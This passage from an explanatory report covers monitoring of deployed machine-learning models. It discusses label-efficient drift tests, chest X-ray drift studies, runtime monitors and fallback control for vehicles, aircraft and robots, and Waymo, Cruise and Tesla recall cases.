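For example, a person labels 50 sign images and finds that the reader got 14% wrong. By the helper's labels, the reader got 10% of those 50 wrong and 12% of another 750 images wrong. This suggests that the 50 images were easier than usual by 2 points. With η = 1, the estimate rises from 14% to 16%.

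Even a very inaccurate helper does not bias the estimate, because on average its mistakes affect both apparent error rates equally and cancel out. This requires the labelled inputs to be a random sample of the same stream. With random labelling, the method has the same kind of false-alarm guarantee as Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, whatever the helper's accuracy or the type of shift, though a poor helper can delay the alarm. If people label only images that drivers complain about, the estimate is biased and the guarantee no longer holds.

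In the experiments, one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs arrived at each step. The researchers allowed a generous 25% chance of a false alarm. A stricter limit would lengthen the delays.

| | Images with growing noise | Language model given harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average error since deployment passes the limit | step 600 | step 280 |
| Alarm with labels and a helper | about step 760 | about step 500 |
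| Alarm with labels only | about step 800 | about step 530 |

After the limit was passed, the helper shortened the delay before the alarm by about 20% in the first task and 12% in the second, which is useful but leaves most of the delay in place. In the image task, an unsupervised method from another group raised no alarm during the trial. Better helpers shortened the delay more. With the language model, the alarm came at step 450 on average when GPT-4.1 supplied the labels and at step 509 with the weakest helper.

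### How scarce labels delay an alarm

A rough calculation shows why. Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of labels that a one-sided bound needs to lie within ε of the measured error rate, with a probability δ of being wrong:

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

A one-sided bound with 95% confidence and a margin of 2 percentage points needs n = ln(20)/(2 × 0.02²), or about 3,745 labels. At 50 labels a day, that takes 75 days. If each label also takes a month to arrive, as a diagnosis might, the result comes after 105 days. A two-sided bound needs about 4,610 labels, or 92 days without the month's delay.

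Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, an error rate near 50%. When a model's error rate is near 5%, its losses vary much less, and a bound that accounts for this needs fewer labels. Detecting that the error rate has passed a limit can also take far fewer labels than measuring it precisely. The last two rows below use the betting test described earlier with the best possible bet size, so their figures are optimistic.

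| Task | Labels | Days at 50 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Measure any error rate to within 2 points (Hoeffding) | 3,745 | 75 |
| Measure an error rate near 5% to within 2 points (Bernstein) | 810 | 16 |
| Detect that the error rate is 12%, with a limit of 10% | 1,420 | 28 |
| Detect that the error rate is 20%, with a limit of 10% | 70 | 1–2 |

Scarce labels are therefore mainly a problem for detecting small or local deterioration. If a model fails on a group that makes up 2% of inputs, 50 random labels a day include only about one from that group on average. Farran's monitor, which checks whether a model's stated probabilities remain reliable, also took much longer to detect changes that affected only part of the input range.

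A long record of good performance can add to the delay. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, like the two that build on it, tracks the average since deployment. If a model has an error rate of 5% for 200 days and then 15%, the average takes another 200 days to reach a limit of 10%, even if every input has a label.

One remedy is to start a new test every day and raise an alarm when any of them does. But this gives up the guarantee that a false alarm will probably never happen. Podkopaev and Ramdas cite a weaker guarantee, that the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ steps. With daily tests and δ = 5%, that could be as little as 20 days. A developer who wants at least a year between false alarms on average has to set δ to about 0.27%, and each test then takes longer to detect a real change. Anyone who judges a model at a fixed date, such as an insurer at renewal, should ask how much of the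 evidence is recent.

### Evidence from chest X-rays

Hospitals have a strong reason to monitor models without labels, since a diagnosis may take weeks to confirm. The two studies below tested monitors on stored images, so they can show when an alarm would have occurred but not whether staff would have acted on it.

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tested drift detection on 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a three-site hospital system in Ontario. They used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to compare recent images with earlier ones, based on a 512-number summary of each image and a classifier's outputs for 14 findings. For the natural experiment with COVID-19, each sample had 500 images, and a 30-day gap separated the two periods.

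The classifier's average AUROC stayed roughly constant through the first wave. MMD flagged both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the wave, though late. Some delay was unavoidable, because fewer patients came in for X-rays early in the pandemic and the researchers widened the time window until it held 500 images. They also didn't correct the p-values for repeated testing, so an occasional alarm in a long series would be expected by chance.

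Kore and colleagues correctly conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to detect data drift. But a stable AUROC could also mean that the drift did little harm to the 14 tasks, and it doesn't establish that the classifier was still safe to use. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so failing to identify it didn't count as an error. Software extracted the reference labels from the radiologists' reports, and it could have become less accurate as the reports changed.

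The researchers then created artificial shifts by replacing part of a 4,000-image sample with images of patients from one group. Replacing 5% with patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm, but for patients over 65 it took 30%. This is partly because the groups differed in size. Young adults made up 6% of patients, so the 5% replacement nearly doubled their share to 10.7%. Patients over 65 already made up 62%, so the same replacement would have raised their share only to 63.9%. Group size can't be the whole explanation, because the monitor detected increases in inpatients, the largest patient class, more easily than increases in outpatients.

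Detection depended heavily on sample size. With 500 images, no increase in the share of men up to the 50% maximum brought the p-value below 0.1. With 4,000 images, a 40% replacement was enough to trigger an alarm. The hospital system produced about 4,000 usable X-rays a month, but a smaller hospital might need most of a year to collect that many.

Badea and colleagues tested whether such alarms indicate harm. They used two public chest X-ray classifiers and altered X-ray images in ten ways, such as blur, noise and lower contrast, at three levels of severity. MMD on the networks' features raised an alarm in 97% of cases, compared with 52% for MMD on five of the logits.

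They also changed the features directly, in directions that have no effect on the final layer's output. All 18 of each classifier's outputs stayed the same to within rounding error. MMD on the features still raised an alarm in all six trials, while MMD on the logits raised none. The alarms correctly detected a change in the features, but that change could not have affected any diagnosis. With the ordinary image alterations, typically about 87% of the change in features had no effect on the five logits.

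A hospital has to decide which kind of harm matters before it chooses whether to monitor a model's outputs or its features. The average change in the predicted probabilities best predicted how much the Brier score, which measures the squared error of those probabilities, would worsen. This signal's typical error was less than half that of a baseline that always predicted the average harm from other kinds of alteration. For the loss in AUROC, the same signal was 63% worse than the baseline, and MMD on the features was the best predictor.

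Badea and colleagues had set a target average AUROC of 0.75 in advance, but their two classifiers reached 0.733 and 0.714. They kept both classifiers and narrowed their claims. The result with harmless feature changes also held for two other networks that scored above 0.75, so poor classifiers are unlikely to explain it.

An alarm that needs no labels can be used to decide when to pay for them, as Kore and colleagues suggest. If a hospital normally labels 50 images a day and raises this to 500 after an alarm, it can collect the 3,745 labels in about eight days instead of 75. The alarm can also show that the labelled sample needs updating. Suppose a model is wrong on 8% of men and 20% of women, and its patients go from 90% men to 90% women. Its error rate rises from 9.2% to 18.8%, but a monthly check on 90 men and 10 women will still give a rate of about 9%.

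## Monitors and fallbacks in robots, aircraft and vehicles

A car may have only a second or two to react to a single bad image, whereas a hospital can collect images for a month before testing them for a change. Vehicles and robots therefore need a runtime monitor, a component that checks the system during operation and can trigger a fallback, such as braking, climbing away from a runway or calling an operator. A detector like those described earlier can be one part of the monitor, but an alarm prevents harm only if the stages before and after the detector also work.

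### One alarm, from sensor to fallback

Suppose a car is driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) in fog, and a person is standing in its lane. The car's object detector, a model that draws boxes around the people and vehicles in an image, should find the person. If it doesn't, the monitor should raise an alarm and the car should brake.

| Stage | What should happen | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The camera records the person | Fog hides the person, or dirt covers the lens |
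| Perception model | The object detector draws a box around the person | It draws no box |
| Monitor | It flags the image | The image gets an ordinary score, or the alarm comes too late |
| Decision | Software turns the alarm into an order to brake | It waits for more frames, or ignores short alarms because most are false |
| Fallback | The car stops | The road is icy, or a lorry is close behind |

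Mishra and colleagues' sign reader failed at the decision stage because it ignored later readings of "unknown" once it had locked onto a name.

A missed person is hard for a monitor to detect because the object detector draws no box and so produces no confidence score for that person. The output looks the same as it would for an empty road.

Without a monitor, perception errors feed directly into the controls. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) simulated an aircraft that steered along a runway using a vision network trained on clear mornings. Rain began after 20 seconds and immediately made the network's position estimates worse, and the aircraft ran off the runway in all 20 runs.

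### The time budget

If an alarm takes t seconds, a car that travels at speed v and brakes at a constant rate a needs

stopping distance = v·t + v²/(2a)

A vehicle moving at 20 m/s travels 20 m before braking starts if its monitor averages scores over one second of frames. Braking at 5 m/s² then takes another 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m. In the table's scenario, the person is 50 m away when the first suspicious frame arrives.

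| Averaging time | Distance before braking | Stopping distance | Speed on reaching the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 m | 40 m | stops 10 m short |
| 0.5 s | 10 m | 50 m | just stops |
| 1 s | 20 m | 60 m | 10 m/s (36 km/h) |
| 2 s | 40 m | 80 m | 17 m/s (62 km/h) |

A large jump in the score can push the average over the threshold early, so the real delay may be shorter. But the table leaves out the time the camera, networks and brakes need, and each extra tenth of a second adds 2 m. If the fallback is a driver who needs three seconds to take over, the car travels another 60 m. Averaging can reduce false alarms, but with a one-second average the car would have to slow to about 18 m/s (64 km/h) to stop within 50 m.

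Standard detector scores don't include this delay. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, trained a simulated robot arm to move a box to a target, which it did in 99 of 100 attempts. They then changed the task in five ways, such as making the box 20 times heavier or making it slide across the table. They counted a fall to the floor, or a fall of more than 10 cm onto the table, as a critical event. Three detectors separated the changed tasks from the normal one with an average AUROC of about 0.90.

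To test whether the alarms came early enough, the researchers replayed each critical event, freezing the arm earlier each time until the box no longer fell. With thresholds that accepted 99% of normal time steps, the detectors raised an alarm in time for only 52% to 65% of critical events on average, depending on the detector. Their false-positive rates were 81% to 85%, because the arm often handled a changed task without an accident.

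### Judging a monitor by the errors it catches

If a car's vision model misses a person in fog, the monitor has to catch the error, whether or not the training data contained fog. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) therefore argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that researchers should judge a monitor by the wrong predictions it discards, not by the OOD inputs it flags. They call the inputs that a model gets right its scope, and everything else **out-of-model-scope** (OMS). Two models trained on the same data can have different scopes, so a monitor that works well for one may work badly for the other.

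They also point out that "OOD" has no clear boundary when inputs change gradually. When they brightened CIFAR-10 images in three steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. Someone has to decide at which step the images become OOD, but it is usually clear whether the classifier labelled an image correctly.

Guérin and colleagues paired each of three ID image sets with nine OOD sets. Three of the nine contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained images altered to fool the classifier. They tested each pairing with two kinds of network, for a total of 54 tests.

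They first simulated a perfect OOD detector, which flagged every OOD image and no ID images. Even on the sets with new classes, it caught less than 93% of the classifier's errors in the median test, because the classifier also made mistakes on ID images. It did worse on the other two kinds of OOD set, where it also discarded many correct predictions.

A perfect OOD detector would probably catch a much smaller share of errors in deployment, where OOD inputs are rarer. In the earlier example, 100 of a car's million daily frames were OOD. If the car's sign reader mislabels 1% of the ID frames, it makes about 10,000 errors on them, so the detector would catch only about 1% of all errors.

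Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors and found that the rankings depended on whether they scored the monitors on catching the model's errors or on catching OOD inputs. Outside-the-Box, which flags features outside the ranges recorded in training, clearly caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out as much on OOD inputs. The benefit of clipping features with ReAct was also easier to see when monitors were scored on errors. A monitor chosen from an OOD leaderboard may therefore not be the best one for catching errors.

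Developers usually fit a monitor to all the training images, including the few that the model misclassifies. Leaving out the misclassified images raised the average share of errors caught by a simple version of the Outside-the-Box monitor from 75% to 77%, while its precision stayed at about 68%.

Developers still have some reason to flag unfamiliar inputs that the model happens to get right, because they know its error rate only for the kinds of input in the test data. A few correct answers on a new kind of input are weak evidence that the next one will be correct.

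### Monitors for landing aircraft

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, use both kinds of monitor and add a third. They tested them on an object detector that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft:

- The operating-domain monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the limits set for a normal approach.
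- The OOD monitor checks the image's brightness, colour saturation, edges and entropy against the training images.
- The model-error monitor checks whether the object detector's internal values fall within the ranges recorded for correct detections.

By this scheme, most of the OOD detectors described earlier are model-error monitors, because they use the model's features or outputs.

The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the object detector had not seen in training. The first two columns of results are shares of all images, and the last column is calculated from them.

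| Monitors | Wrong and accepted | Right but rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating domain | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model error | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors cut undetected errors by almost half, but they also rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting the same number at random would have left undetected errors on 12.0% of images, not much more than the 10.5% with the monitors. The model-error monitor lowered the error rate among accepted images the most, which supports Guérin and colleagues' argument.

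The results slightly understate the monitors' performance. An operating-domain monitor is supposed to reject images from outside the permitted approach, even if the object detector reads them correctly. The researchers also used a strict definition of error that counted a box drawn slightly off the runway as wrong. Dario and colleagues still conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

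### Predicting missed people

A developer with enough labelled examples can train a monitor to predict one dangerous kind of error. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, did this for images in which an object detector misses at least one person. Their monitor works as follows:

1. It takes the object detector's internal features for the image.
2. It runs the same image through DINO, a general-purpose vision network that learned from images without labels.
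3. Small trained networks turn each set of features into a list of 64 numbers.
4. The monitor accepts the image if the two lists are similar enough and rejects it otherwise.

The researchers trained the monitor on tens of thousands of photographs, each labelled by whether the object detector had found everyone in it. They set the monitor's threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate. The object detector found 64.3% of the people across all 2,693 test photographs, and 84.5% of the people in the photographs that the monitor accepted.

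Three OOD methods that used the object detector's own features reached 65.1% to 65.5%, barely better than having no monitor. They were at a disadvantage because they learned only from images without missed people. But a classifier with the same labels and only DINO's features reached just 69.1%, so combining the two networks' features seems to matter a lot.

The monitor only rejects images, so the 84.5% doesn't mean that the system found more people. Because one missed person makes an image unsafe, the monitor probably rejects many crowded scenes. A car can't skip a crowded street, so it would need a fallback for those images.

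The monitor also helped much less on unfamiliar kinds of image. On drawings, paintings, tattoos, handmade objects and bad-weather photographs, it raised the average share of people found from 29.1% to 34.2%. For bad weather alone, the share rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. These results contradict the paper's conclusion, which gives a figure of 85% for both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of image.

Running DINO as well as the object detector takes extra time, which Zimmermann and colleagues didn't measure. They suggest checking only some video frames. If the system checked every tenth frame at 30 frames a second, a car moving at 20 m/s would travel almost 7 m between checks.

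### Why the monitor and the model fail together

A monitor is most useful when it works on the inputs the model gets wrong. If it depends on the same features, training data or sensors as the model, it tends to fail on those inputs too.

The clearest reason a monitor fails along with its model is that both use the same features. Dario and colleagues added noise, blur, fog and brightness to the runway images. With the heaviest noise, the object detector was wrong on 81.6% of images, and the model-error monitor caught only about 6% of those errors, compared with 20% of errors on the original images. The noise disrupted the detector's internal values, which the monitor relied on. The OOD monitor, which measured the image directly, rejected all of these noisy images.

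However, the OOD monitor caught only about a sixth of the object detector's errors on images with a medium level of a blur that imitates frosted glass. The detector was wrong on 38.6% of these images. The blur may not have changed the four image properties enough for the monitor to detect it. In the thickest fog, the monitor rejected 95% of images, although the object detector was right on 71%.

Shared training data can cause the same problem. Suppose the people who labelled the training images did not mark anyone half hidden behind a parked car. The object detector may learn to ignore such people, and a monitor trained on the same labels will learn to classify these images as safe.

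Shared sensors are the hardest cause to remove with software. If fog hides a person from the camera, the image lacks the information a second network would need to find them. The monitor might flag the fog, but it can't detect the person. Radar might, because it doesn't depend on the camera image.

A separate sensor helps only if it measures something related to the failure. The operating-domain monitor used the aircraft's position and angle, so image noise could not disrupt it, but it also could not detect that noise. When the model and the monitor share a cause of failure, multiplying their individual failure rates understates how often both fail.

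### When stopping is not safe

A car that stops in a traffic lane can cause a crash or block an ambulance, and an aircraft on its final approach cannot stop at all. Even a robot arm bolted to the floor can't always make a situation safe by freezing. In Haider and colleagues' test with the sliding box, freezing the arm could have prevented only 27 of the 68 critical events (40%), however early the alarm came. The best detector in the test raised an alarm in time for 32% of the events, so a better fallback could have helped more than a better detector.

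The right response also depends on what has gone wrong. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (Ho, Ginting and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for a four-legged robot that reads gauges in offices and industrial sites. The monitor uses two world models, which here are networks that predict the next frame of a video. One was trained on videos of good readings and the other on videos of known failures, such as a gauge hidden behind a pipe. A large prediction error from either model means that the video is unlike those that model was trained on.

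| Which model predicts the video well? | Classification | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model of good readings | Success | Wait for the command to move on |
| Only the model of known failures | Known failure | Note the gauge and return to it later |
| Neither | Anomaly, such as glare or blur | If the gauge is distant and blurry, zoom in and try again |

The monitor correctly classified 41 of 45 good readings, 34 of 37 known failures and 48 of 53 anomalies when each threshold was set to accept about 90% of a separate set of calibration videos. These results are probably optimistic, because the researchers compared three settings on the test videos and this one gave the best balance. At 95%, the monitor got 34 good readings, 33 known failures and 41 anomalies right, and at 100% it got almost none right.

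Ho and colleagues also report that the monitor classified videos an average of 1.8 to 3.5 seconds before a human observer could. They measured this lead at the 95% setting, so it can't be paired with the best accuracy figures. On the real robot, one classification took about three minutes, mostly because the data had to be sent to an outside computer. A gauge reading can usually be delayed that long, but a car at 20 m/s would travel 3.6 km in that time.

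### Keeping a recovery path open

A fallback that is safe now may be unavailable a few seconds later. A delivery drone can land in a field if its vision fails, but not while it is above a busy road. Sinha and colleagues' method, **fallback-safe control**, therefore has the drone plan for a vision failure before it happens. It builds on model predictive control, in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Each round works like this:

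1. The planner makes a normal plan that uses the vision network's estimates, and a fallback plan that afterwards relies only on other sensors, such as those for speed and tilt.
2. The fallback plan must end in a **recovery set**, a group of states in which the drone can stay safe without vision, such as standing in a field. It must work for any wind and any vision error within stated limits.
3. Both plans must begin with the same move, and the drone makes that move.
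4. If the monitor then raises an alarm, the drone follows the rest of the fallback plan. Otherwise, the planner starts again.

The drone's main and fallback plans begin with the same move, so the fallback still works if the alarm comes at the next step. If the planner can't find a new fallback, the drone can follow the old one.

In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road with safe landing areas on both sides. It slowed near the road and crossed only once it had a plan for landing on the far side. A drone that looked for a fallback only after its vision failed came down on the road. In another simulation, the drone's vision failed during a landing and it used its fallback plan to climb away, while a drone with an ordinary planner crashed. Both simulations assumed a perfect monitor, so they tested only the planning.

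For a real monitor, Sinha and colleagues set the threshold from trial runs. Engineers record the anomaly score when the vision error first exceeds its limit in each run, then choose a threshold that would catch nearly all of these first faults. The probability that a trip stays safe is then at least

1 − δ − 1/(n + 1) − d

where δ is the chosen miss rate, n is the number of recorded faults, and d measures how much the faults in use differ from those in the trials, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. With δ = 4%, 99 recorded faults and d = 0, the guarantee is 95%. Limiting the risk to 5% takes more than 19 recorded faults, and limiting it to 0.1% takes more than 999. With fewer, the monitor can meet the limit only by always raising an alarm.

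The guarantee doesn't require a good detector, because a poor one leads to more false alarms, not more missed faults. However, it does require several other things:

- The drone must have a valid fallback plan at the start of the trip.
- The wind must stay within the stated limits, and the planner must have an accurate model of how the drone moves.
- The other sensors must stay accurate when the vision fails.
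- The faults in use must resemble those in the trials.

The last condition is the hardest to check. Engineers can make d zero by running the trials in the same range of conditions as the real trips, with the same controller and a way of knowing the true vision error. But if they run the trials in rain and the drone later encounters snow, d could be close to 1, and the formula would guarantee almost nothing.

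## What robotaxi and driver-assistance failures show

Robotaxis, which carry passengers without a driver, regularly meet conditions that no trial included. In the United States, some of the failures become public through recalls. A carmaker that finds a safety defect must file a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, even if the remedy is only a software update. The carmaker writes the report, so its account of the cause is not a finding by NHTSA. Most of the recalls below come from Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Its cars drive far more than its rivals' cars, so having more recalls doesn't show that they are worse.

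In several of these cases the car detected the hazard, and the failure came later, in the decision or the fallback.

### Hazards the car detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Floodwater then swept it into a creek (Claims Journal, 2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because its cars might slow but not stop for such water on faster roads.

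Detecting the water was not enough to prevent the incident. Slowing down is a reasonable response to many uncertain hazards, but it does not keep a car out of deep water. Waymo did not state how certain the software was. If the software rated the water as probably shallow, the fault may lie partly in that estimate or in the threshold for stopping.

The school-bus recall of December 2025 has a less obvious cause. Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, and stay stopped. Waymo's cars slowed or stopped for such buses, then set off again too early. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced this to two pieces of software that worked badly together:

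1. An older feature moves the car along when it is in the way of a priority vehicle, such as a bus.
2. A release of 20 August 2025 changed how the car predicts what other road users are about to do.
3. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly conclude that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on.

The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known case occurred on 22 September. Waymo counted 12 traffic citations and no collisions, and recalled 3,067 vehicles.

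A detector that compares camera images with training data would probably not have flagged these buses, because the change was in the software. A test on many events over time was more likely to reveal the fault. Waymo's engineers found it in October while analysing a rise in the rate at which its cars passed stopped buses.

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives the car's speed as 17 mph and says that the car braked and the child reported minor injuries. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child Raises* reports that the girl had climbed out of a stopped car in a line of traffic during drop-off, and that NHTSA is investigating whether the robotaxi took enough care. The open question is whether the car should have been more cautious before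 the hazard appeared. A child, a parked car and a school are each familiar to a driving system, so the useful warning was their combination.

### Remote staff as a fallback

A Waymo car can send a question to a remote worker when it is unsure what to do. On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic signals in San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation before crossing. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge of requests created a backlog and delayed some answers. Head Topics reported that stalled cars blocked streets and held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes. Waymo shut down the service, and people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand.

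Suppose ten remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. With five requests a minute, cars rarely wait long. But if a power cut turns off traffic signals and 200 cars stop at them in the same minute, the last one waits about ten minutes, even though every car has followed its instructions. A company that sets staff numbers from the average request rate assumes that requests are largely independent, but a power cut can trigger many of them at once.

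Remote workers can also give the wrong answer when they have only one question to consider. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the best-documented example. On 12 January 2026, in clear daylight in Austin, Texas, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on the opposite side of the road. It sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

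The software had stopped the car and sent the right question to a worker, so the failure came from the human fallback. The NTSB did not explain the worker's answer in its preliminary account. The car was already in a safe position, and waiting for the bus to leave would have caused little delay. Requiring stronger evidence to drive on than to stay put might have prevented the violation.

### Hazards the car missed or misread

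Waymo's recall over freeway construction zones shows failures of recognition more clearly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles and 13 events. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way.

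Waymo attributes the Bay Area events to cars that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. Better perception would address only the second fault, because a car that recognises the cones and swerves through anyway needs different priorities. Waymo's June update changed both perception and priorities, and made the cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone.

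The Phoenix closures were planned in advance, so a car could in principle have been given a list of them. Such a list is a separate source of information that glare or a misread sign does not affect, much like the position check in the aircraft monitor described earlier. Waymo included measures of this kind in its remedy, but they cannot help when a crew closes a lane at short notice.

A later recall involved an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic. A Waymo car followed the officer's directions but was in a collision after something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo finished an update for such intersections on 6 November 2026.

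The most serious misclassification happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, after a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, struck her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise gave this cause in a recall filing that November, which covered 950 cars. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, the company lost its state permits for driverless service and driverless testing.

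Pulling out of traffic is a sensible fallback after many minor collisions. After this one, it caused further injuries because the software had detected the impact but not the person under the car. A monitor that correctly reported only "collision" would not have provided enough information to choose a safe response.

Driver-assistance systems rely on the driver as the fallback. Tesla's Full Self-Driving steers and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.4 million Teslas after four reported crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. The agency set out to assess whether the system could detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately.

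Detecting when the cameras cannot see is difficult for any such system because the main evidence may be the same images it uses for driving. A warning also has to leave the driver time to take over, so an alert that appears just before the crash is useless even if the system counts it as a detection.

### Problems that returned after a fix

Waymo's fixes were followed by further events of the same general kind.

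| Problem | Fix | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses | Software update, complete on 17 November 2025 | Most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after that date |
| Flooded roads | Limits on where and when cars drive, from 20 April 2026 | Cars got stuck in Atlanta on 20 May |
| Construction zones in Phoenix | Changes to freeway operations after the April events | Seven cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on 18 May |
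| Construction zones generally | Software update, complete on 29 June 2026 | California barred the cars from its freeways in November |

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo said in December 2025 that a software update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. The Austin school district had already told NHTSA of five more incidents in November. Some of these may have involved cars that had not yet received the update, which Waymo rolled out over 12 days. But another Waymo car illegally passed an Austin school bus on 25 March 2026, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*.

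In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 of the vehicles to review whether the remedy had worked. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

The update may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the update was complete, while the period afterwards was much longer. If 12 incidents occurred in those two months and 18 in the next six, 60% would have come after the update, but the monthly rate would have fallen from six to three. The later incidents may also have other causes, such as the remote worker's mistake in January. NHTSA intends to establish the causes in its review.

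Waymo had no software remedy for flooded roads when it filed the recall, and NHTSA told it to submit an amended report with one. In the meantime, Waymo used weather information and map changes to keep cars off faster roads that might flood. These measures failed in Atlanta on 20 May because the water rose before the National Weather Service had issued any flash-flood alert, one of the signals Waymo relied on, The Next Web reported.

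A videographer for the Atlanta Journal-Constitution who happened to be in one of the cars reported that it got stuck three times and once drove into a flooded road at normal speed (AJC, 2026). If she judged the speed correctly, the car may not have detected the water at all, which would be a different failure from the one in San Antonio. Weather alerts would not help with flooding from other causes, such as a burst water main, and Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about such flooding.

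Waymo's cars had trouble with construction zones again in the autumn. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" after three of them entered construction zones in Burlingame, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Waymo stopped freeway driving nationwide and filed a new recall on 19 November. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles and cites 11 entries into closed lanes, but there is no final remedy yet (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events.

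Philip Koopman, in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, argues that the repeated failures cast doubt on how Waymo validates its quick fixes. He also raises the possibility, without asserting it, that a switch to end-to-end machine learning has made the software harder to repair. The limits of training on examples may partly explain the failures. A fix based on closed-ramp signs in Phoenix may not help with a row of cones in the Bay Area, just as training on some outliers did little to help with others in the experiments described earlier.

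### Comparisons with human drivers

Waymo responds to this record by citing its crash rates. It has claimed twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers (Bloomberg Government, *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents*, 2025) and 95% fewer crashes that cause serious injury.

Waymo researchers wrote the main peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers, which appeared in 2025 and covered 56.7 million miles. Waymo employees also co-wrote a separate comparison of insurance claims published by the reinsurer Swiss Re, so neither study is independent of the company. The crash counts are more trustworthy than this suggests, because Waymo has to report crashes to NHTSA and outsiders can check them. Choosing a fair human benchmark involves more judgement than counting crashes.

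A robotaxi can crash less often than human drivers overall and still be much worse in rare conditions. In a hypothetical example, human drivers have 1 crash per million ordinary miles and a robotaxi has 0.2. For every million ordinary miles, each also drives one flooded mile, on which the chance of a crash is 1 in 1,000 for a human and 1 in 10 for the robotaxi. The robotaxi's total is then 0.3 crashes, compared with 1.001 for humans, so it has about 70% fewer crashes overall but is 100 times more likely to crash on a flooded mile. A passenger choosing a taxi on an ordinary day should care mostly about the overall rate, but an engineer deciding whether to operate in a storm should look at the flood rate.

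Crash rates also leave out some failures. The school-bus violations in Waymo's recall caused no collision, so they don't count as crashes, and neither does delaying an emergency vehicle. Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison between Waymo and human drivers at Waymo's current mileage. US drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles, and Waymo had driven about 170 million miles by June 2026, according to Curry in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. A fleet as dangerous as the average driver would have about two deaths on average over that distance, and would have none roughly one time in eight.

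The roads robotaxis drive on also change. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* notes that Waymo began freeway rides for the public only in November 2025, so its older mileage is weak evidence about freeway safety. In August 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission (2026) approved service in more of the state and with a new type of vehicle. A crash rate from the old operating domain may not hold in the new one, just as a classifier's test accuracy may not hold on data that differ from its test set.

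### What incident reports leave out

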